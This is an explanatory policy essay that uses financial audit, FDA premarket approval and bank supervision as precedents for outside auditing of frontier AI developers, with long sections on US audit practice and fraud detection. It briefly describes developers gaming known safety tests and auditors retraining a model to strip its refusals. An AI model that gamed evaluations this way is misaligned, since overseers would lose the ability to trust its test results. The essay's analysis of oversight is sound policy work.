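# Financial audit, FDA premarket approval and Basel III bank supervision as precedents for overseeing AI developers from the inside

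## What does it mean to oversee an organisation from the inside?

Financial audit, premarket approval and bank supervision have long let outsiders examine a private organisation's work using material it does not publish. Accountants examine a company's books. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls how firms test new drugs and medical devices, and decides whether the firms can sell them. Government examiners monitor banks for as long as the banks operate. People who write about AI policy have been drawing on all three to ask whether outsiders could similarly examine frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI systems at or near the limit of current capability.

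Someone who sees only a finished product, or only its maker's report, can't tell how the maker produced it or what the maker left out. A balance sheet can add up and still omit a debt. A firm can run five trials of a drug and publish the two that went well. An AI company can announce that its model passed a safety test without disclosing how many versions of the test it tried first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, whether its result carries over to other situations, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

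The main reason not to make companies publish everything is that much of the missing material is confidential for good reasons. Loan files contain details of customers' finances, and trial records describe patients' illnesses. A developer that explained exactly how its safeguards against bioweapons work would help people get round them. Much of the material also takes an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might never sell a dangerous model and instead use it only inside the company (internal deployment), where no customer or journalist can test it. They propose letting qualified outsiders see the confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on.

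The people who oversee a company from the inside have to be independent of it. Many of its staff can already see the material, but their salaries, colleagues and launch dates give them a conflict of interest. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier AI, explains that financial audits come from outside because a company's incentives in reporting on itself conflict with the market's need for transparency.

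### Deep access

Deep access means access to what an organisation does not publish or sell, such as its records, raw data, systems and staff. For an AI developer, Brundage and colleagues include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with employees.

A modern AI model is an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. When someone types in a request, the model computes a long series of intermediate values, called activations, and then its answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access that an outsider can have to a model. An auditor might, for example, want to know whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

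- With black-box access, she types in requests and reads what comes back. She might ask the same thing in two hundred wordings and count the refusals.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside. She might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and notice that a refusal only narrowly beat the first line of a recipe.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights and activations, and lets her train it further. She could retrain it on a few examples until it stops refusing, and find out what it knew all along.
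- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, the company's own test results. She could search the training data for papers on nerve agents, or discover that the company's testers had raised the same worry months earlier.

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three. An auditor who had all of a developer's documents but couldn't query the model couldn't run any tests on it. Definitions of these categories also vary slightly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses evidence in AI auditing, counts source code and the training procedure as white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box access.

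Casper and colleagues think an auditor gains a great deal from the extra depth. An auditor who can only ask questions has to guess which of a vast number of possible inputs matter, and will tend to miss failures that only an unusual input sets off. A developer who knows the questions in advance can also correct the answers to those questions and leave the underlying flaw in place. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box testing, which is easy to repeat and shows how the system would actually behave in use, but treats it as the minimum an auditor should have. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary but far from sufficient.

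Each deeper level of access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Even the word probabilities in the grey-box example can let a clever outsider work out a model's size and some of its architecture, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes. One compromise, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model through an interface but gives them no way to copy the weights.

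Charnock and colleagues also separate access to the model from two other things an evaluator needs, namely information about it and time. The time on offer ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. They then define three overall access levels, which rest mainly on the first two:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information.
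- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

Time is probably the easiest of these to overlook. An auditor who has the model's full weights for three days may well learn less than one who has a month but can only send the model prompts.

AI companies still largely decide which outsiders get what access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, and said it would give "wide-ranging access" to a different institute.

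### Attestation, permission and supervision

In a financial audit, a company's managers draw up its accounts, and an independent accountant examines the underlying records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes audits as reviews of claims that management has certified. The claims cover both the figures and the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for preventing and catching its own errors and fraud. In this process, called attestation, the auditor either vouches for management's statement or declines to. The auditor does not judge the quality of the business, so a company that loses a lot of money can still get a clean opinion if its accounts show the loss.

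The FDA governs a product in development. The sponsor, the firm that runs the trials of a drug or device and applies for its approval, must carry out the tests that the rules require, and it cannot proceed unless the agency gives permission based on the results. This kind of regime is called approval regulation. The FDA's control starts well before the sale, since it can block a trial of a new drug before the first volunteer takes a dose. Strictly speaking, "premarket approval" is the FDA's route for the riskiest medical devices, such as replacement heart valves. New drugs go through a separate application, but the basic arrangement is the same, and in wider use the phrase covers both.

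Bank supervision continues for as long as a bank operates, with no final verdict that ends it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as the combination of strong powers to gather information and discretion over what to do with it. Supervisors may read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level, look at a new product before launch, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

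The Basel Committee's *Basel III* page describes Basel III as an internationally agreed set of measures, developed in response to the financial crisis of 2007–09, that sets minimum requirements for internationally active banks. The committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors from its member jurisdictions. Under its *Charter*, the committee's decisions have no legal force, and its members commit to writing the standards into their own law. An examiner's power to enter a bank and ask for its files therefore comes from national law, not from Basel III itself. In the United States, the statute reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations* lets examiners of national banks make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath.

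The difference between attestation, permission and supervision matters most when the outsider finds something wrong. An auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion, leaving investors, lenders and the authorities to react. The FDA can keep the product off the market. A bank supervisor can start by raising the problem informally and work up to a formal order, with considerable discretion over how quickly to escalate. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to check from the authority to stop. Auditors can only check, while the FDA and bank supervisors can also stop what they find unacceptable. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that independent evaluators of AI can examine and warn but can't stop anything, which puts them closest to auditors, though without auditors' legal standing.

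These labels describe only what each regime mainly does. Auditors come back every year. The FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after a drug is on sale, and Wills counts food and drug safety among the fields where supervision is already well established. The three regimes compare as follows in the United States.

| | Who looks | When | What they may see | What they can stop | Who pays | Who learns the result |
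|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit of a listed company | A private accounting firm | Every year, around the annual accounts | Records, staff explanations and internal controls that bear on the accounts | Nothing directly; the firm can withhold a clean opinion or resign | The company | The public gets the opinion; the company's board gets the detail |
| FDA premarket approval (drugs and high-risk devices) | FDA reviewers and inspectors | From before human trials to the decision, with some monitoring after sale | Trial plans, trial data, trial sites and factories | A trial, or the sale of the product | Sponsors, through fees, and taxpayers | The sponsor; the public gets approvals and a summary of the reasons |
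| Bank supervision | Government examiners | Continuously at the largest banks, at intervals elsewhere | All the affairs of the bank | Particular practices and, at the extreme, the whole business | Banks, through fees | The bank and its regulators; very little reaches the public |

In all three cases, the organisation under examination pays at least part of the bill, but it doesn't always choose the examiner. A company hires its audit firm. For national banks, the statute has a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, appoint the examiners and set the charges the banks pay.

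The last column shows a bigger difference. Audits are done so that outsiders can read the conclusion, but American bank examinations are close to secret, so an examiner can have deep access without the public learning anything new. The law firm Gibson Dunn explains that US regulators treat examination reports as their own property, with severe penalties for anyone who discloses them without permission. Federal Reserve rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, also protect any information derived from these reports. The Comptroller can publish a report on a national bank, but only if the bank has failed to act on the recommendations within 120 days, and only after giving 90 days' notice.

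### Why these three

Other industries, especially aviation and nuclear power, also offer precedents. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American regimes, including the audit of annual reports and the approval of medical software, to work out who should audit advanced AI. An earlier survey, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), lists company audits and the FDA's audits of clinical trial data among existing audit programmes.

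Financial audit appeals because it is familiar, and NTIA calls it "an obvious referent" for AI. Brundage and colleagues find in it perhaps the richest set of analogies, since auditors already handle highly sensitive information and check both specific claims and the controls that produced them. Drug approval appeals because the firm that wants to sell the product has to produce the evidence first. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's argument, explains the appeal of bank supervision by observing that banks are complicated, change quickly and can go from healthy to ruined between two scheduled inspections. It adds that only eight American bank holding companies receive the fullest Federal Reserve supervision, and puts the number of US companies at the AI frontier at three to six, so dedicated teams of supervisors would be affordable.

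Interest in financial regulation as a model for overseeing AI has grown during 2026. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts the buffers and stress tests that regulators built after 2008. Thomas (2026) writes that in April he proposed an AI version of the self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. By July, he adds, Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had each put forward closely similar plans.

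A precedent can show that a mechanism is feasible. Banks let officials read their confidential files and stay in business, which is a pretty good answer to the objection that no company could survive this. But feasible mechanisms can work badly. In the spring of 2023 regulators closed First Republic Bank, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, all of which had supervisors. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, ranks them as the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets. These failures don't show that supervision is useless, because nobody can count the failures it prevented, but the regime's existence is not in itself a reason to copy it.

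An oversight regime may exist for reasons other than its effectiveness. Pharmaceutical approval became mandatory in the United States after sulfanilamide, a medicine, killed more than 100 people in 1937, as Brundage and colleagues recount, and the thalidomide disaster of 1957–61 brought further requirements to show that drugs work. Rules that follow a disaster may be good ones, or they may mainly reflect what frightened people at the time. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* warns that its own method has a similar weakness, because nuclear power and finance may have their intensive regimes partly for political reasons. Stein and colleagues also acknowledge that their nine case studies describe how the regimes operate and do not directly measure whether the audits are effective. Measuring effectiveness requires evidence about results, such as how many frauds auditors miss and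 how many harmful drugs the trials keep off the market.

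## How does a financial auditor get inside a company's books?

A company whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must publish annual accounts audited by an independent accounting firm. The firm follows the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002 to regulate these auditors. For example, a listed company that makes kitchen appliances might earn $100 million a year before tax and be owed $60 million by the shops that stock its products. An audit of this company would run roughly as follows.

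### Planning the audit

The audit committee, a group of directors with no management job at the company, hires the accounting firm and agrees its fee. This keeps the finance director from choosing his own examiner. The committee also gets some information about the firm's quality. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, notes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that New York Stock Exchange rules require the auditor to report to the committee every year. The report must describe any material issues that peer reviewers or official inquiries have raised about the firm's audits in the past five years.

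The auditors then work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 12*, since renumbered AS 2110, requires them to study the company and its business environment, learn how its internal controls work, and review what their own firm learned when it decided to take the client. At the appliance maker, they might learn that sales staff earn a bonus on December's figures, so the staff have a reason to record January's deliveries early.

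Each figure in the accounts involves several claims, which auditors call assertions. The $60 million on the balance sheet implies that the debts exist, that the list of them is complete, and that the shops will probably pay. The auditors assess the risks to each assertion separately, because a test that would expose an invented debt may not expose a missing one.

They also decide how large an error has to be before it matters. Under the US Supreme Court's test, an error is material if a reasonable investor would probably see the correct information as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. Auditors turn this into a number, commonly using a rule of thumb of 5% of pre-tax profit, or $5 million here. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has warned since 1999 against relying on the percentage alone. Even a $1 million error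 can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or triggers an executive's bonus.

Several errors can each fall below $5 million and still add up to more than that, so auditors set a lower limit for each account. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, calls this limit "tolerable misstatement". For the money the shops owe, the auditors might choose $3 million. American audit reports don't disclose these limits, so an investor who reads a clean opinion can't tell how big an error the auditors were prepared to overlook.

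### How much testing is enough

The auditors can't check every transaction, so they need some way to decide how much checking will do. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially wrong. It depends on three other risks:

- Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material error or fraud before anyone considers the company's controls.
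- Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent the problem or catch it in time.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it too.

Auditors often write the relationship as a multiplication:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Auditors choose a target for audit risk, estimate the inherent and control risks, and solve for the highest detection risk they can accept. If the target is 5%, inherent risk is 80% and control risk is 50%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%.

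Among 100 companies in the same position, 80 would have a material error, and the companies' own controls would catch 40 of these. The auditors can miss at most 5 of the remaining 40, a detection risk of 12.5%. If they find that the controls are useless, control risk rises to 100% and all 80 errors remain. The auditors can still miss only 5, so they have to test more to bring detection risk down to 6.25%.

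The amount of extra work depends on the test. If the auditors pick individual dollars at random from the $60 million and examine the invoice behind each one, and $3 million is false, each pick has a 5% chance of finding a false dollar. It takes 41 picks to bring the chance of missing all the false dollars below 12.5%, and 55 to bring it below 6.25%. Bad controls therefore add about a third to the work on this account, assuming the auditors recognise every false invoice they examine.

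The PCAOB version of the formula splits detection risk into two parts. One is the risk that the error gets past broad comparisons, such as a check of recorded sales against the number of ovens that left the factory. The other is the risk that it gets past detailed tests of individual items. If the comparisons would catch half of all material errors, the detailed tests in the first example could have a 25% chance of missing an error and the audit would still meet its target.

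These numbers are less scientific than they look. The PCAOB says that the model is not meant as a mathematical formula covering every factor, and the inputs are the auditor's judgements, so an auditor who wants to do less testing can rate the controls favourably. Fraud causes a deeper problem, because the person committing it may also be in charge of the controls. A procedure that catches half of all honest mistakes might catch none of a finance director's false entries, since the finance director can forge the documents that the auditors ask for. Control risk and detection risk then rise together, and a calculation based on the company's record of ordinary errors will greatly underestimate the risk.

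### Testing the controls and the figures

Companies usually have a rule that nobody pays a supplier until the order, the delivery note and the invoice agree. To see whether staff follow it, the auditors sample payments from across the year and look for evidence that staff compared the documents. They might decide that they can rely on this check if staff skip it no more than 5% of the time. According to the PCAOB, a sample of 60 payments with no lapses would support relying on it, while a sample with two or more probably would not. This is because if staff skipped the check on 5% of payments, the chance of finding no lapses in a random sample of 60 would be less than 5%.

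An unapproved payment may still be proper, so a lapse in a control isn't necessarily an error in the accounts. Some controls leave no documents to sample, such as a rule that the person who orders goods can't also pay for them. To test these, auditors have to watch people work and ask them questions.

The auditors then check the figures themselves. They trace recorded sales back to contracts and delivery records, attend the count of ovens in the warehouse, and search the ledger for odd entries, especially ones that senior people made late in the year. When they find errors in a sample, they estimate the total. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who checks 50 items out of 1,000 and finds that the company has overstated them by $3,000. Since she checked one item in twenty, she projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole account. She compares this with the tolerable misstatement,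 leaving a margin in case the sample understates the error. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, a projection of $10,000 would be reassuring, but $45,000 would be too close to the limit.

Sampling a company's records won't reveal what the company left out, such as an unrecorded debt. So auditors also start from evidence outside the account. To find unrecorded bills, for example, they check whether any payments the company made after the year ended were for goods that arrived before then.

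Some of the best evidence comes from outside the company. In a procedure called confirmation, auditors write directly to the company's banks and customers, ask what they hold or owe, and receive the replies themselves. The company shouldn't handle the letters in either direction, since it could alter them. Under the amendments in the Federal Register (2023), auditors should confirm cash held by third parties and, normally, money owed by customers. They can also get evidence by looking directly at the records of a knowledgeable outsider. The PCAOB applies this standard to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Confirmation matters a great deal when a company invents its cash, as the German payments firm Wirecard did, but it depends on the reply coming from a real and honest bank.

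Near the end of the audit, the chief executive and the finance director sign a letter to the auditors stating, among other things, that they have handed over all the financial records and the minutes of board meetings, know of no unrecorded transactions, and have disclosed any fraud they know about. The letter is weak evidence by itself, because executives who have faked the accounts will presumably sign a false letter too. But it commits them to specific statements that a prosecutor can later quote. The auditors can't substitute the letter for testing, and they can't give a clean opinion if the executives refuse to sign it.

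### The opinion

Before the firm issues its report, a second partner who did not work on the audit reviews the team's main judgements. The firm then gives one of four opinions on the accounts:

- An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that the accounts are fairly stated, in all material respects, under the accounting rules.
- A qualified opinion means that they are fairly stated except for a particular problem, such as one warehouse that the auditors could not inspect.
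- An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are not fairly stated.
- A disclaimer means that the auditors could not get enough evidence to form an opinion.

Accounting rules and auditing rules come from different bodies. For accounting, NTIA explains, the SEC recognises the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit organisation. Auditors therefore have detailed external standards for judging whether accounts are "fair", and don't have to devise their own.

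Even when auditors give a clean opinion, they add a paragraph saying so if they have substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year. They also describe the parts of the audit that involved especially difficult judgements.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor's objectives are to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, and to issue a report with an opinion. Reasonable assurance is high but falls short of certainty. The PCAOB doesn't attach a percentage to it, so the 5% in the worked example is only an illustration. An auditor can do everything properly and still sign off on accounts that turn out to be wrong, while a poor audit may never be noticed if the accounts happen to be right.

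The auditor's promise covers fraud, although auditors have sometimes behaved as if it didn't. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC's accounting staff reported shortcomings in how auditors dealt with fraud and warned against focusing on the risk of honest error and overlooking signs that managers might be concealing something.

### Why companies open their books

British company law gives auditors a right of access to a company's books at all times. American law gives the auditors of listed companies no equivalent general right, so they cannot demand entry the way a bank examiner can. A listed company lets its auditors in mainly because it needs their signed audit report.

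Securities law requires audited accounts in the annual report, and a stock exchange can eventually remove a company that fails to file one. The SEC generally doesn't accept accounts that come with a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. If the appliance maker kept its auditors out of a warehouse that held a large part of its stock, they could not give a clean opinion, and the company would not have a valid annual report. The threat of a qualified opinion therefore usually leads managers to hand over the files or correct the figures before the auditors write anything.

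The auditors can also resign, and the company then has four business days to tell the public. It must disclose any recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. It must also ask the departing firm for a letter stating whether the firm agrees with the company's account, and file that letter too. Investors tend to see a sudden resignation as a sign of trouble. If the auditors discover a serious illegal act and the board won't deal with it, a separate provision of securities law can require a report to the SEC within days.

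It is illegal for a company's officers or directors to mislead, pressure or manipulate an auditor to make the accounts misleading. Those who do so wilfully can face up to 20 years in prison, as can anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation.

This arrangement gives auditors extensive access to a company without any official having to authorise each request. But it only works if auditors are willing to use it. A firm that resigns loses a client, so it has a reason to avoid asking for files that the company might refuse to hand over.

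### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at large companies, most famously the energy trader Enron. The Act changed the incentives of the people involved in an audit and extended the audit to cover the systems that produce the accounts, but it kept the basic method the same.

The chief executive and finance director now have to certify each periodic report personally, which makes it harder for a chief executive to claim that someone else was responsible for the accounts. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and any fraud involving management. An executive who wilfully certifies a report that he knows doesn't comply can go to prison for up to 20 years.

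Section 404(a) of the Act requires management to assess whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to examine them too and give a separate opinion, although smaller companies and many newly listed ones are exempt. The auditor looks for "material weaknesses", meaning flaws serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that a material error will get through. A single material weakness at the end of the year produces an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the auditor did enough extra testing to give the accounts themselves a clean opinion. Investors can therefore learn about a serious flaw before it leads to a wrong figure. Some people who sent comments to NTIA want listed companies to assess their controls over AI risk in a similar way, with auditors attesting to the result.

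The Act also tries to keep auditors independent of their clients. A firm can't keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets or run its internal audit while also auditing it, because the firm would be checking its own work. Other services, including most tax advice, need the audit committee's approval. The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to colleagues after five years. The accounting firm itself can stay for decades, so the new partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client.

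Finally, the Act ended the profession's control over its own rules by creating the PCAOB, but the rules themselves changed slowly. The new board took over the standards that the accountants' professional body had written, intending this to be an interim measure, and adopted AS 1000 to replace the most basic of them only about two decades later (Federal Register, 2024). The sampling standard behind the worked examples above still has an effective date in 1983.

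### Who inspects the auditors?

The PCAOB registers accounting firms, writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work, and can investigate and punish them. More than 1,600 firms worldwide are registered with it, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Each year it inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects most of the others at least once every three years.

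The inspectors choose completed audits to review, partly at random and partly by looking for complicated or risky areas. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* do not let the firm limit or influence the choice. According to Kramer, inspectors examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in the 2025 round. For each area they pick, they interview the audit team and read the working papers, which are the auditors' record of what they tested and found. If something looks inadequate, they discuss it with the firm and look at any further documents. If they still aren't satisfied, they describe the problem on a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing.

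The inspectors also look at how the firm is managed. The US Code (2019) requires the board to evaluate each firm's quality control system as well as selected audits. Inspectors may read partners' personnel files to see, for instance, whether the firm promotes people for careful auditing or for bringing in business.

The report that follows sorts the findings by type. Part I.A lists audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules. The report identifies the audited companies only by letters, such as "Issuer A", so investors can't tell from it whether the audit of a company they invested in was deficient. Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control, which become public only if the firm fails to fix them to the board's satisfaction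 within 12 months.

According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, a firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the PCAOB before publication, and it can ask the SEC to review the findings once the report is final. Both processes are confidential. The PCAOB still publishes far more than bank supervisors do, and Kramer describes it as the only American regulator with inspection powers that must publish a report on every inspection.

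The main limit on these inspections is that the inspectors have no direct access to the company's managers or its underlying books. They work from the papers that the auditor kept and whatever the company has published. A finding in Part I.A therefore doesn't usually establish that the accounts were wrong, only that the auditor lacked good enough grounds for saying they were right. More worryingly, if a company fools its auditors with good forgeries, the working papers may look tidy and give the inspectors little reason to object.

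### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB still has all these powers in late 2026, although the House of Representatives passed a budget bill in 2025 that would have eliminated it. The Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which appoints the board's members and must approve its standards and budget, has since changed the board's leadership and resources.

SEC chair Paul Atkins pushed out the board's previous chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025 (Ho 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair along with three other new members, and kept only one member of the old board. Logothetis had retired in 2019 after 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four firms that dominate the market (PCAOB 2026). His background gives the board expertise it needs, but also makes it look closer to the firms it inspects.

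The SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the PCAOB, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%, as CFO Dive reports. Most of the money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and stockbrokers, so the board doesn't depend on the accounting firms for its income, but it does depend on the SEC to approve its budget. The board has approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. That would be about 12% less than in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

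The new board is also changing what inspectors concentrate on. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, one member promises more attention to firms' quality control systems and enforcement focused on significant violations. A new quality control standard, which the board amended in September 2026, is due to take effect on December 15. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the firms' own internal assessments to find risky clients, which he thinks could let the board inspect more audits. This could be a sensible use of a smaller staff, since a firm usually knows which of its clients are troublesome. But it could also let firms indirectly steer inspectors towards some files and away from others, which the current procedures are supposed to prevent.

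The board published its latest reports on the largest firms in August 2026. They were so favourable that Kramer suspects someone softened the findings, though he admits he is speculating about a process that outsiders can't see.

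## Do audits find what companies hide, and does it matter who pays?

### What inspectors find in auditors' files

The reports that Kramer distrusts cover inspections from 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares their results with those of the two previous years. Each rate below is the share of inspected audits listed in Part I.A of the inspection reports, where the PCAOB puts audits that a firm signed without enough evidence. The last row comes from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), and its 2024 figure is an estimate.

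| Deficient audits, by year of inspection | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |

The deficiency rate for all firms had climbed from 29% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). Small firms tend to do worst. The 2024 rate was 61% among firms that belong to no global network and audit 100 or fewer listed companies.

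Inspectors deliberately look for audits likely to have problems, so their findings don't show that two in five American audits are bad. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) shows the effect. In 2024 inspectors chose 48 of the firm's audits for their risk and 16 in other ways, mostly at random. They found that 17 of the 48 audits chosen for risk were deficient, about a third, compared with one of the other 16.

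A deficient audit can also accompany correct accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a defence of the profession by its industry body, reports that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This is only partly reassuring, because inspectors who never see the company's books would often be unable to prove the accounts wrong.

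The latest improvement is hard to interpret. Kramer calculates on CLS Blue Sky Blog that the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been about 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer replies that the PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but has not explained this one.

The PCAOB has also become less active in enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that it brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and that penalties halved to about $17.6 million. But its inspectors still faulted a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton, and 66% of the brokerage audits they picked that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).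 If the PCAOB has softened its findings, it has done so mainly for the largest firms, which is roughly what Kramer suspects.

### Who exposes fraud?

Deficiency rates measure how well auditors support their opinions, not whether they catch fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied detection more directly in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, collecting all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identifying who had exposed each one. They started from shareholder lawsuits against companies with more than $750 million in assets and excluded weak cases, such as those that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million.

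In the 2007 working paper, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with exposing 19% of the cases, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14% and the SEC 6%. Employees, whom nobody had hired to look for fraud, exposed more of it than auditors. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

In the 2009 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues report that access to information and the prospect of a financial reward both make people more likely to expose a fraud. Employees have access, and if their company has defrauded the government, American law can also give them a share of the money recovered. Auditors have plenty of access too, but an auditor who exposes a client gets no reward and probably loses the client.

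This count somewhat understates how much fraud auditors catch. If an auditor notices a false entry and makes the finance director remove it before the accounts are published, the case never enters the sample. The study only measures who exposed frauds that had already got past the auditors at least once.

It also leaves out the frauds that nobody exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there were by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest accounting firms at the time. After Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, were also searching those clients for similar frauds. About a fifth of large listed companies had used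 Andersen, so this was close to an experiment that put a fifth of them under intense scrutiny.

Suppose that 3% of ordinary companies turned out to have been committing fraud before the scandal, and that 9% of Andersen's former clients did. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at the Andersen clients, then the true rate was 9% everywhere and ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three. In general:

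share of frauds normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

The real ratio depended on how Dyck and colleagues defined fraud. It was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 0.34 for restated accounts (excluding clerical errors), 0.47 for all securities fraud, and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action over accounting. Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. They infer that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If between a third and a half of all frauds come to light, and auditors expose 14% of those, then auditors publicly expose only about 5% to 7% of all frauds at large companies.

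Both assumptions behind the formula could be wrong. The scrutiny surely missed some frauds at Andersen's clients, and it probably exposed some extra ones elsewhere, because everyone was more suspicious after Enron. Either error would mean that less than a third of fraud normally comes to light. But if Andersen's clients were already more prone to fraud, the method would overstate how much fraud goes undetected. Dyck and colleagues compared them with other companies on eight measures of fraud or its warning signs for 1998–2000, and found them no worse.

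Nervous new auditors may also have forced companies to restate accounts that were debatable rather than dishonest. The "frauds" in the study are all allegations, because the companies settled before any court ruled on intent. The estimates have also changed since a 2014 draft, in which Dyck and colleagues estimated that one in four frauds was detected and one in seven companies was involved in fraud. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but only a large error would overturn the conclusion that most corporate fraud stays hidden.

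### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, hid debt in partnerships. Under the accounting rules of the time, a partnership could be left out of Enron's accounts if independent investors controlled it and had put in at least 3% of its capital. In one partnership, Chewco, cash from Enron's side backed part of the supposedly independent money. Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, cutting its past profits by nearly $600 million, and went bankrupt the following month.

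Andersen had given Enron clean opinions throughout. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building and had done some of its internal auditing, so they had about as much access as an auditor could want. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

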